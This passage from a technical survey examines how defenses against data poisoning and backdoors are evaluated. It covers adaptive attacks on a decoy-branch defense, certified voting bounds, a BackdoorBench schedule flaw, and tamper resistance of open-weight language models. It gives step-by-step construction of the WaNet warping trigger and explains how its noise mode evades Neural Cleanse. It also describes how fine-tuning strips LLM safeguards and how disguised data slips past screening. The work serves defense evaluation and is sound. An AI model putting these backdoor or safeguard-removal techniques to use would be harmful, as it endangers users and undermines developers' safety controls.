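*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example for a neural network with a training-time defense. The defense adds a small side branch from the input to the classifier, parallel to the main network. The side branch is too simple to learn much about ordinary images but picks up triggers quickly. Extra loss terms push the side branch and the main network to learn different things. After training, the defender removes the side branch and, ideally, the backdoor with it. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of ten existing attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point.

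Zhu and colleagues then designed three adaptive attacks, each aimed at an assumption behind the defense. The attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and how the defense works. It could make invisibly small changes to the poisoned images, but could not interfere with training after releasing them.

| Attacker's aim | Network | Attack success reported before the defense | Attack success with the defense | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with the defense |
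|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the network learn poisoned images more slowly | ResNet-18 | 99.99% | 0% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Keep the side branch from learning the trigger | ResNet-18 | 99.84% | 0.01% | 81.0% | 94.2% |
| Make the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones | WRN-16-1 | 80.84% | 1.90% | 75.6% | 90.0% |

The defense left the attack with hardly any success. But the accuracy figures suggest that the table compares models trained in different ways. In the other experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-18 reached about 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. So the 88.2% and 81.0% appear to come from the surrogate models that the attacker trained for ten epochs while making the poisons, and the defended figures from new networks trained from random weights.

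Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimized triggers transfer poorly from one training run to another. If that is why the attacks failed, they might also have failed in a new network without the defense. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 99.99% to 0% is due to the defense.

The attacker also prepared for only part of the defended pipeline. To keep the decoy side branch from learning the trigger, the attacker practiced on a network that had this branch but not the extra loss terms, which provide most of the protection. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two-branch network without those terms, the ordinary BadNets attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

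A stronger adaptive attack is also worth trying because the defense can fail when its side branch is the wrong size. The image-warping WaNet attack succeeded 1.3% of the time when the branch had its usual two blocks of layers, but 81.7% of the time with one block and 80.4% with three. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for setting the branch's size from the main network, and they suggest adjusting it when new attacks appear. But a company can't measure the success rate of an attack it doesn't know about, so it would have to rely on the rule. An adaptive attacker might look for a trigger that is as hard for the two-block branch as WaNet's is for the one-block branch.

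### Reading an adaptive attack that fails

An evaluator learns more from an adaptive attack that succeeds than from one that fails. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, the worst-case success rate against that pipeline is at least about 60%, however the attacker found the poisons. If it never succeeds, the evaluator has learned only that these particular poisons don't work.

The experiments by Koh and colleagues show how easily a weak adaptive attack can mislead. An earlier version of one of their attacks took two of the five filters into account but let the poisons spread out. Against two of the other filters, it could not push the spam classifier's error above 11%. Placing the poisons close together and handling whole-number word counts better raised the error to 18.3%. Their strongest attack caused only 10.0% error against the filter that removes badly fitted examples until they added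 the step of choosing a bad model in advance. Both weaker versions were adaptive in some sense, so someone who had stopped there would have reported that certain filters hold up against adaptive attackers.

If an attack fails against the defended pipeline, the evaluator should run the same poisons through the undefended pipeline with new random seeds before crediting the defense. If they fail there too, the attack itself is at fault. The attacker may have fitted the poisons to one surrogate model, in which case preparing them on several would probably help.

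An evaluator can also learn from attacking a version of the defense that is known to be weak, such as the decoy defense without its extra loss terms. An attack that can't beat that version can't adequately test the full one. If the attack beats the weak version but fails against the full defense, the evaluator can allow more poisons or larger changes until it succeeds. Reporting the budget at which it succeeds is more useful to readers than reporting only success rates of zero.

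For a comparison with no defense, an attacker who prepares for the defended pipeline P should also get to prepare for its undefended counterpart U. The defense's contribution in the worst case is then

max s(U, D) − max s(P, D), each over all D in 𝒟

where the best D can be different in the two terms. The test of adversarial training by Geiping and colleagues came close to this. Gradient matching demonstrably worked in the undefended pipeline, so its failure against the defense says more than the zeros for the decoy branch do.

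### How much the attacker should know

A common objection to adaptive tests is that no real attacker knows so much. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues agree that perfect knowledge is unrealistic in most cases, but assume it to study the worst case. Koh and colleagues give a more practical reason for assuming that the attacker knows the test examples. An attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to pass every article from one website has chosen those examples, and so knows them.

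To measure how much knowing the test set helps an attacker, Koh and colleagues also repeated the spam attacks with an attacker who had never seen it and used the clean training data instead.

| Attack | Spam test error, test set known | Spam test error, test set unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The attacks caused five to seven points less error, but even the weakest still more than tripled the 3% error on clean data. Results varied more when the attacker knew the test set but assumed the wrong λ. When the defender filtered by distance from the class average and regularized ten times less than the attacker expected, error fell below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack.

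The attacks also remained effective against four of the filters when the defender used a different loss or a rougher optimizer than the attacker had assumed. But the filter that removes examples the model fits badly prevented much of the damage in these cases. To evade that filter, an attacker has to predict the defender's model fairly accurately, so a company that relied on it would be relying on the attacker not knowing its loss function or optimizer.

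Relying on that is risky if the defense is public. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, and many users would probably keep its default settings. An attacker may not have the exact training set, but if the model was trained on scraped photographs, the attacker can collect similar ones. Koh and colleagues expect that a similar dataset would work for their attacks if the training set is large, though they didn't test this.

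The objection holds for details that an attacker is unlikely to learn. A defender draws the random seed after the attacker has released its data, so an attack that needs the seed is unrealistic. An attacker would also find it hard to obtain a trusted validation set that never leaves the company. An evaluator can therefore test the defense against two attackers, one who knows everything that could plausibly leak and one who knows only what is public. If the defense stops only the second, the company knows which details it has to keep secret.

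### A bound for every poison within a budget

Searching for attacks can't prove that a pipeline is safe, however good the attacker is. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) argues for provable defenses partly for this reason. It accepts that attack success rates depend heavily on the evaluation settings, but notes that attacks still work in many settings and that someone may develop stronger adaptive attacks.

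A provable defense provides a certificate, a guarantee that no poison within a stated budget can change the model's answer to a particular input. The proof holds however the attacker chooses the poisoned data, so it covers adaptive attackers who know the whole pipeline.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves such a guarantee for the defense of that name, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. The trainer assigns each example to one of k parts using a number computed from that example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, then trains one model on each part in a repeatable way. If two classes tie in the vote, the one with the lower class number wins.

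If the attacker adds or deletes one example, only one part of the training data changes. The other k − 1 models train on the same data as before, so at most one vote can change.

Let the winning class have a votes and the runner-up b. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. After m additions or deletions, the gap is at least

a − b − 2m

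The winner is safe if this is positive, or if it is zero and ties go to the winner. The largest safe m is therefore (a − b)/2, rounded down, if ties go to the winner, and (a − b − 1)/2, rounded down, if they go to the runner-up.

If 50 models vote 34 to 16 for "stop sign" over "speed limit", nine changed votes make it 25 to 25. The answer therefore stays the same after nine additions or deletions if ties go to "stop sign". If ties go to "speed limit", it stays the same after eight, which leave the vote at 26 to 24.

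Altering an existing example uses more of this budget than adding or deleting one, because it amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one. The new version may land in a different part, so one altered image can change two votes. Four altered images can change eight votes, which still leaves "stop sign" ahead 26 to 24, but a fifth can bring the total to ten and make "speed limit" win 26 to 24. The certificate therefore covers only four altered images, however ties are broken. If the attacker changes only a label and the assignment ignores labels, the example stays in its part and can change only one vote.

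The company has only the dataset it collected, which may contain poison. It can still use the bound, because the total number of additions and deletions between two datasets is the same in either direction. If the votes are 34 to 16 and the attacker made at most eight changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer might still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that poison didn't cause it.

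For a backdoor, the certificate has to cover the image with the trigger on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection assumes the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. A sticker large enough to hide a stop sign could fool a clean model, and the certificate would then guarantee the wrong answer.

The certified budgets are small for difficult tasks. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or deletions on MNIST, 20 on the German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one addition, so the gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10, which altered 500 images, made 1,000 changes. An attack that exceeds the certified budget won't necessarily succeed, so the evaluator still has to search for one that does.

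Certificates and attacks are most useful together, because a certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage and an attack gives a lower bound. Koh and colleagues describe a case where the two agree. An earlier method by Steinhardt and others bounded the damage that poisoned data can do to certain linear classifiers protected by filters. It gave useful guarantees for two image datasets but not for the Enron emails or the movie reviews. Koh and colleagues' new attacks also did much less damage on the image datasets than on the two text datasets.

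### Changes that void the proof

The voting bound holds for one training algorithm, in which each model depends only on its own part of the data. A company can break this condition without noticing. If it shuffles the dataset and assigns the examples to parts in order, one extra image can shift all the others into different parts and so affect every model. One poisoned example can also affect every model if the company uses the whole dataset to fit a preprocessing step, tune the learning rate or learn the features from which every model starts.

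Adding a second defense can do the same. Suppose the company filters the full dataset for outliers before splitting it. A few poisons might change which clean images the filter removes, and those images could come from many parts. The proof still holds if the company filters each part separately, using nothing from the other parts.

Training also has to be repeatable, because the proof assumes that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and use the part's number as the random seed. If a model's votes vary between training runs, the company can't assume that the untouched models would have voted the same way on clean data. If the company replaces the 50 models with a single one trained to imitate them, perhaps to save computation, it loses the certificate because there is no longer a vote.

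The theorem still holds if the company uses a different architecture, optimizer, augmentation or number of parts, as long as it treats every part separately and repeatably. But the vote counts can change, so the company has to retrain all the models and count again. The 34 to 16 vote might become 28 to 22, which would certify three additions or deletions if ties go to the winner and two if they don't. A certificate published for one training recipe therefore can't replace a test of another.

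Some changes require a new proof. Finite Aggregation, the method in *Improved Certified Defenses*, uses each example to train more than one model. One poisoned example can then change several votes, so the simple count no longer applies. The paper derives its own bound, which improves on the original.

Levine and Feizi also describe a version in which every model learns from all the images, without labels, and from the labels in its own part of the data. It can certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 changed labels, but only if the attacker cannot add or alter images, because even one added image would reach every model. A company that scrapes its photographs from the web would have to use the plain version, which tolerates far fewer poisoned examples.

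## Attacks that come with their own training procedure

With adaptive attacks and voting proofs, the defender trains the model, but in a training-controlled attack, the attacker does. Nobody can test a training-time defense against such an attack as published, because both require control of the same training run. The defense never operates if the attacker trains the model, and having the defender train it removes whatever part of the attack depended on controlling the training.

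Papers and benchmarks still report results for these pairings, but someone has to change the attack to get them, and what the results mean depends on the change. For example, researchers have used WaNet, an image-warping attack, both as a training-controlled attack and as poisoned data.

### A trigger made by warping

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) assume an attacker who fully controls training and hands the model to customers, who deploy it unchanged. They therefore set aside training-time defenses, which are designed for attackers who only supply data.

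The trigger is a slight distortion of the whole image. The attacker creates it once, before training:

1. Lay an evenly spaced grid of k × k control points over the image. Nguyen and Tran use k = 4, so there are 16 points.
2. Draw a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point. Divide the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength s, set to 0.5.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points, so that every pixel has its own shift.
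4. Limit any shift that would reach beyond the edge of the image.

In symbols, the warping field is

M = φ(↑(ψ(R) · s))

where R holds the random shifts, ψ divides them by their average size, ↑ interpolates and φ applies the limit. Each pixel of the warped image takes its color from the shifted position in the original. The attacker uses the same M on every image, both in training and later to trigger the backdoor.

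People find the distortion hard to see. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and had them sort 25 original and 25 warped pictures of traffic signs. The participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 94.2% and an attack success rate of 99.6%.

During training, each image goes through one of three modes, chosen at random.

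| Mode | Share of images | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | unchanged | correct |
| Attack | 10% | warped with M | attacker's choice |
| Noise | 20% | warped with M plus new random shifts | correct |

Without the noise mode, the backdoor still works and clean accuracy is about the same. But the network learns the fine pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind, instead of the particular warp M. This makes the model easy to catch with Neural Cleanse, a defense that inspects trained models. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. Without the noise mode, a patch of a few scattered dots was enough for the attacker's target class.

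Images in the noise mode contain similar traces but have correct labels, so the traces no longer predict the attacker's label and the network has to learn M instead. Models trained this way passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets that Nguyen and Tran tried.

WaNet's noise mode protects the backdoor from someone who inspects a finished model. It has no obvious use against a training-time defense and could make the backdoor harder to learn, which matters when researchers turn WaNet into a data-only attack.

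### Turning WaNet into poisoned data

Huang and colleagues wanted to test DBD, their three-stage defense, against WaNet. Their threat model lets the attacker change the training set in any way but not the architecture or the loss. WaNet's threat model gives the attacker full control of training, but they noticed that the attack changes only the images and labels and uses a standard loss, schedule and architecture. They therefore rewrote the official code so that the attacker supplies a dataset.

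Their reading is reasonable because all three modes replace one image and label with another, and the attacker fixes M before training starts. But an attacker who only supplies data has to choose each image's mode and random shifts once, while one who runs the training can choose new ones every time the image comes up. The data-only attacker also has to apply the warp before the defender crops and flips the images, which is how Huang and colleagues applied it. When the defender flips an image, the warp is flipped too and no longer matches the one the attacker will use later.

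The attacker may also need access to more of the data than the poisoning rate suggests. Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and set the noise rate to 0.2. If the noise rate means the same as in the original paper, the attacker altered about a quarter of the training set, and most of the altered images kept their correct labels.

With the original grid and strength, WaNet succeeded 98.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 as a data-only attack against a model with no defense. DBD reduced the success rate to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.2%.

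The original settings failed on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where the images are 224 pixels wide instead of 32. Huang and colleagues had to search for a warp that the network would learn. The table shows some of their results without a defense.

| Grid size k | Strength s | Noise mode | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | off | 78.3% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 1 | off | 77.6% | 15.0% |
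| 128 | 1 | off | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| 224 | 1 | off | 81.0% | 96.2% |
| 224 | 1 | on | 79.4% | 31.7% |

They chose the 224-point grid at full strength and dropped the noise mode because it greatly weakened the attack. DBD then cut the attack success rate from 96.2% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%. With the same warp settings on photographs of faces, DBD cut the attack success rate from 98.8% to zero.

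These tests are sound for a company that trains on images from strangers. The attack worked as poisoned data before Huang and colleagues added the defense, so the low attack success rates aren't due to a failed conversion. Dropping the noise mode made the attack stronger, which made the ImageNet test harder for DBD. DBD was tested against the noise mode once, on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet trigger, however, is quite different from the one in the original paper. With 224 control points across an image 224 pixels wide, every pixel gets its own random shift, so the image no longer bends smoothly. Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible only when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. The ImageNet result therefore shows that DBD can stop a strong warping trigger, but a person checking the images might well have noticed it first.

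The result also doesn't show how well WaNet evades inspection, which was the purpose of the noise mode. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, WaNet without the noise mode still had a 99.3% success rate after Neural Cleanse was applied. This isn't comparable with the original experiments, in which Neural Cleanse detected models trained without the noise mode, because the grid, strength and images had also changed.

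None of this applies to a client with a dishonest contractor, who can simply leave DBD out.

In addition to their main tests with ready-made poisons, Huang and colleagues tested DBD against an attacker who knows about the defense. Because their threat model only lets the attacker supply data, they ruled out the most direct attack, which would interfere with the self-supervised stage so that the poisoned images still form their own cluster. Instead, the attacker trained a copy of the backbone on the whole clean dataset and searched for a trigger that would make this copy cluster the poisoned images together. The trigger could cover the entire image. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defense and 1.0% of the time with DBD. Huang and colleagues suspect that the trigger stopped working because the defender trained a new backbone from different random weights.

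WaNet is fairly easy to convert because the attacker fixes the warp in advance. In other training-controlled attacks, such as LIRA, the attacker can learn the trigger and the weights together, so the trigger is fitted to a model that the defender will never train. A tester could still apply the trigger to images and release them as data, but a low success rate might only mean that the trigger doesn't work on a new model. Repeating the training run without the defense would reveal this.

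### The same pairing in a benchmark

BackdoorBench covers both kinds of attack, so it faces the same conflict. Wu and colleagues class WaNet as training-controlled, along with attacks such as BPP, whose trigger reduces the image's range of colors, and Input-Aware, which makes a different trigger for each image. They list a poisoned dataset as the input to anti-backdoor learning and DBD, and a backdoored model as the input to most defenses that act after training. A tester who pairs WaNet with anti-backdoor learning therefore has to supply WaNet's poisoned images rather than its backdoored model.

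*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, preprint, October 2026) used BackdoorBench's code to test anti-backdoor learning against WaNet and BPP, and describes the defense as retraining from scratch. The defended model therefore doesn't use the weights from the attacker's training run. In such a test, the defense faces only the attacker's data, and the label "training-controlled" describes only the attack as originally published.

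The labels don't specify the data exactly. Before citing a result of this kind, a tester should check in the code whether the dataset includes the noise-mode images and whether the warp is applied before or after augmentation.

The measured loss of accuracy is also ambiguous. BackdoorBench compares the defended model with the model from the attack run. If the defense retrains from scratch, the two models are trained separately, so any difference between the attacker's training settings and the defense's will look like an effect of the defense. Xu and colleagues found that the attacker's settings can also distort the figures for defenses that act after training.

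### A learning rate that never fell

Training procedures usually lower the learning rate over time, because large steps make fast progress early and smaller ones let the weights settle. By default, BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly over the whole run. WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware are instead set to cut the rate to a tenth of its current value at four milestones, epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400.

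These learning-rate milestones make sense in the attacks' original code, which trains for 1,000 epochs for WaNet and BPP and 600 for Input-Aware. BackdoorBench kept the milestones but shortened training to 100 epochs, so training ends before the first drop and the learning rate stays at 0.01 throughout.

Xu and colleagues report that the 2022 BackdoorBench paper exempts training-controlled attacks from the default schedule and lists these milestones for WaNet and Input-Aware. The exemption fits the threat model, since an attacker who trains the model also chooses the schedule. But in the original schedules for these attacks, the learning rate does fall. BackdoorBench copied the milestones but not the length of the run, so its pipeline matches neither the original attack setup nor its own default.

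The models attacked with WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware were undertrained. Xu and colleagues looked at 31 combinations of CIFAR dataset, network and poisoning rate (5% or less) on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In 30 of them, these models had the three lowest clean accuracies.

Many defenses that act after training include further training on clean data. In BackdoorBench, the defender has 5% of the clean data and may train for 100 more epochs. If the attack's training run stopped before the model was fully trained, these extra epochs can raise clean accuracy, so the defense seems to improve the model's performance on clean data.

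### The twin that was never poisoned

To find out how much of this gain had to do with the backdoor, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each poisoned model. The twin has the same architecture, schedule and random seed, but its poisoned images are replaced with the originals. They then applied the same defense to both models. With Q for clean accuracy, the two costs are

reported cost = Q(poisoned model) − Q(poisoned model after the defense)

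cost to the twin = Q(twin) − Q(twin after the defense)

The twin has no backdoor, so its drop in accuracy under the defense can't come from removing one. Xu and colleagues call this drop the tare, after the weight of a container that a scale subtracts. A negative drop means the defense raised accuracy.

BackdoorBench has a check that blocks attacks with no poison, so most of the twins contain ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. With ten images, the Blended attack succeeded 11% to 16% of the time, so they used one image for that attack. They also bypassed the check and trained some twins with no poison, which changed the harm to the twin by at most 0.35 points.

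Next, they swapped the learning-rate schedules, giving WaNet the cosine schedule that BadNets normally has in BackdoorBench and BadNets the schedule that never lowers the rate. They changed nothing else. If the warping attack itself caused the odd results, WaNet should still have produced them with the new schedule. The table gives averages over 11 seeds and three defenses: fine-tuning on clean data, fine-pruning (which removes seldom-used neurons and then fine-tunes) and NAD (which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide its repair).

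| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defense | Cost to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (benchmark's setting) | 91.5% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | cosine | 94.2% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets | cosine (benchmark's setting) | 93.7% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.1% | −2.08 points |

Whether the gain was positive or negative matched the schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of attack, schedule, seed and defense.

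Plain fine-tuning, for example, left the twins at about 93.5% accuracy whichever schedule they had started with, so a twin that started at 91.5% gained 2 points and one that started at 94.2% lost 0.7. When a defense brings every model to the same accuracy, the measured drop is the starting accuracy minus that level, so it mostly reflects how well the attacker trained the model.

The poisoned models changed in the same direction. In the runs where WaNet had worked, the three defenses appeared to raise clean accuracy by 3.07 points with the benchmark's schedule but by only 0.25 points with the cosine schedule, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

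Xu and colleagues advise against subtracting the twin's performance drop from the reported one to estimate how much of the drop comes from removing the backdoor. The poisoned model usually starts with lower performance than its twin, which may explain part of the difference between the two drops. Xu and colleagues report both drops side by side without correcting them.

The effect also appears in BackdoorBox, another toolkit. Xu and colleagues cut a 200-epoch WaNet run there to 100 epochs but left its milestones at epochs 150 and 180. Fine-tuning then raised the twin's accuracy by 6.1 points. When they moved the milestones to epochs 50 and 75, the gain disappeared. Pruning without further training lowered accuracy under both schedules, as expected if the gains come from finishing the training.

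### Effects on attack success and on published claims

The schedule also affected the attacks. With BackdoorBench's schedule, WaNet reached an attack success rate of 90% in only 8 of 11 runs. In the other three, it succeeded 37%, 64% and 75% of the time, although clean accuracy looked normal. With the cosine schedule, all 11 runs reached 90%. Someone who trained only one model with BackdoorBench's schedule would have had about a one in four chance of testing a defense against a backdoor that had only partly formed.

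Removing a backdoor was sometimes harder in an undertrained model. The three defenses reduced BadNets' success rate to 5% or less in all 33 trials with the cosine schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell. An evaluator who used WaNet's schedule for BadNets might conclude that these defenses are unreliable. Xu and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because they didn't set out to test it.

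BackdoorBench's overall rating conceals the unusual accuracy gains. If ΔA is the drop in attack success and ΔQ the drop in clean accuracy, the rating is

½ · [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1]

When a defense raises clean accuracy, ΔQ is negative and the formula counts it as zero. A defense with a 3-point gain gets the same rating as one that leaves accuracy unchanged, so readers can't tell from the rating that a model was undertrained.

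Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose defenses against backdoors already in a model. They judged that two of the papers rely mainly on the undertrained models to claim that their defense does not reduce accuracy. One of the two proposes a defense called TSBD and reports an average accuracy of 91.34% before the defense and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's released code on WaNet's twins, accuracy rose by 1.1 points with the benchmark's schedule and fell by 2.6 points with the cosine schedule. Only one person classified the papers, so the count of two is less certain than the experimental results.

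The ranking of defenses hardly changes. For a given attack, every defense that repairs a finished model starts from the same model, so a low starting accuracy helps them all. With the cosine schedule, only 3 of 28 pairs of defenses changed places in the WaNet ranking, and the differences within those pairs were too small to be reliable. A reader who only wants to know which defense does best against WaNet can still use the leaderboard. The accuracy figures are misleading for comparing WaNet with other attacks, averaging over attacks or claiming that a defense doesn't reduce accuracy.

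The reported gain is also real for a client who receives an undertrained model with a backdoor, because fine-tuning will make the model more accurate. Fine-tuning would help about as much if the model had no backdoor, so the gain is not evidence that removing a backdoor does not reduce accuracy.

All of this comes from a single preprint, whose experiments use a few older networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of its predictions failed. For instance, not every defense returns models to a fixed level, and at 1% poison most attacks didn't work well enough to test. But the main claim is easy to check, because the milestones are in BackdoorBench's public configuration files.

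Twins are useful even when the schedule is normal. On BadNets with the cosine schedule, seven defenses lowered the accuracy of poisoned models by 2.3 points on average and that of the twins by 2.0. Anti-backdoor learning was the exception, lowering the accuracy of the poisoned models by about 9 points and that of the twins by 33. When there is almost no poison to find, it isolates and unlearns clean images instead. A company that doesn't know whether its data are poisoned should want to know this before using the defense, but could not have learned it from an evaluation on poisoned data alone.

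### Two tests that respect the threat model

A tester who wants to use WaNet or a similar attack has to decide who trains the model. If the defender does, the attack has to be supplied as a dataset. The tester produces a fixed set of altered images before training, with the triggers already added, and the defender's pipeline handles augmentation and training. The attack must then succeed in the same setup without the defense before the tester adds the defense.

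The report should call the result a data-only version of the attack and list what changed. For the ImageNet test of DBD, the list would include the finer grid, the greater strength and the missing noise mode. The report should also give the share of all images that the attacker altered, including those with correct labels. This test supports the claim that DBD stops a data-only version of WaNet with a 224-point grid, but not the broader claim that DBD stops WaNet.

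If the attacker trains the model, the tester needs a defense that acts after training, such as pruning or fine-tuning. The attacker should then be able to use its whole procedure, including the noise mode and a learning-rate schedule suited to the length of the run. For WaNet and BPP in BackdoorBench, deleting the scheduler setting restores the cosine default. Input-Aware has no cosine default, so Xu and colleagues moved its milestones to epochs 30, 60 and 90, which raised the poisoned model's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 93.1%.

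The tester checks in every run that the backdoor works, then gives the defender the finished weights and whatever clean data the threat model allows. Running the same defense on a matching model that was never poisoned shows how much of any change in accuracy would have happened without the poisoning.

The attacker and the defender can also train the model one after the other. A company might download a backdoored model and fine-tune it on its own data with a training-time defense. The attacker then controls the starting weights and the company controls the fine-tuning, so the assumptions no longer conflict. A test of this case should start from the attacker's weights, because a defense that works when training begins from random weights may fail when the network already contains a backdoor.

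## Defenses for models that other people will fine-tune

A developer who lets other people fine-tune a model must expect that some will want to remove its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a released model keeps its safeguards when others fine-tune or edit it.

The table of control leads to two quite different tests here, because the provider still runs the training when it hosts fine-tuning but not when the weights are published.

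### A short menu or every possible pipeline

Let ℋ be the set of pipelines that a hosted service's options allow, and let the attack success rate s(P, D) be the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answers. The provider wants

max s(P, D) over every P in ℋ and every D a customer could upload

to be small. If the service offers three learning rates and three numbers of epochs, ℋ contains nine pipelines, and the provider can test each of them. If the defense fails at the highest learning rate, the provider can stop offering that rate.

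When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't rule out any fine-tuning procedure, so testing a defense against one fixed pipeline shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the measured result.

A provider that hosts fine-tuning also has more defenses to choose from. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses change the model before anyone else gets it. Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the customer's training run, for instance by mixing in safety examples or adding a term to the loss. Post-tuning defenses repair the model afterwards. A hosted service can use all three, but anyone who downloads public weights can skip the last two, which leaves only the alignment-stage defenses.

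A provider can also monitor how customers use a model, and patch or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of this works for published weights. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Even in a hosted service, the customer chooses the data and may be able to choose training options such as the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service, the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning-rate option. A provider who tests a defense only at the default options could miss such a difference. The provider may also screen the uploaded data, but Hossain and colleagues note that customers can disguise harmful training data to evade screening. A test of a hosted service should therefore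 include the screening and let the attacker try to evade it.

### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

Most alignment-stage defenses discussed here use some form of min-max training. The developer plays the attacker, fine-tunes a copy of the model to remove its safeguards, and then adjusts the original so that the attack does less harm. If a(θ) stands for the weights after attack a, the ideal objective is

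min over θ, max over a in 𝒜, of L(a(θ))

where L is low if the attacked model still behaves safely. For published weights, 𝒜 would have to contain everything a downloader might do. Nobody can compute that maximum, so the developer picks a few attacks to simulate.

A well-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR replaces the maximum with an average over a training set of attacks, 𝒜_train, and adds a term that keeps the model useful:

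min over θ of λ₁ · E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average E runs over attacks from 𝒜_train, L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and the two λs set the balance. The training goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The developer draws several attacks from 𝒜_train and fine-tunes a copy of the model with each.
3. The developer measures L_TR on the attacked copies and averages its gradients.
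4. On harmless text, the developer computes L_retain, which penalizes poor predictions and internal activations that differ from those of the model in step 1.
5. The developer updates the original weights with both gradients and goes back to step 2.

Computing the exact gradient in step 3 would require tracing how every weight affects the whole fine-tuning run. TAR avoids this by writing a(θ) as θ + δ, where δ is the total change the attack made to the weights, and treating δ as a constant. The gradient at the attacked copy then applies directly to the original.

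The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model whenever the attacker's loss was high, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about its next word, training eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout its run.

A related failure can occur across attacks as well as within one, because the objective covers only the attacks in 𝒜_train. A model can do well on it by becoming hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes in general, or only along the particular routes that the simulated attacks take through weight space. An attacker who uses different data or a different learning rate takes a different route and may get around the defense. The defender has to guess the attacker's fine-tuning pipeline, much as a poisoner has to guess the victim's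 training pipeline.

### TAR and its later tests

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, such as one who fine-tunes for 500 steps. They excluded anyone prepared to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards. They tested whether TAR could keep a model from relearning expert knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. They also tested whether it could keep a model refusing harmful requests.

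The tests of TAR were unusually broad for 2024. They used up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training, and varied the data, computing budget, learning rate, schedule, optimizer and batch size. On average over these attacks, TAR protected the restricted knowledge far better than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability.

An average across attacks is suitable for comparing methods, but not for supporting a claim about published weights. If a safeguard holds completely against 24 attacks and fails completely against two, its average is excellent, but a downloader will use one of the two that work. When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their test set. This is a good way to improve a defense, but it partly fitted the final version to the test, so attacks by other people are better evidence.

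Hossain and colleagues, citing a review, write that papers on defenses against harmful fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses withstand several hundred. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Qi and others pointed out in 2025 that many of these defenses had not been comprehensively tested against attackers who fine-tune all of a model's weights.

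The same paper ran such an attack on TAR's released Llama-3-8B model. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 74% of test requests, compared with 77% for a Llama model that had received only ordinary safety training. The two models had different training histories, so the 3-point difference does not cleanly measure TAR's effect. On a smaller model, the paper's own version of TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, but the paper had shortened TAR's training to match the budget of the other methods.

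### Searching for the worst case

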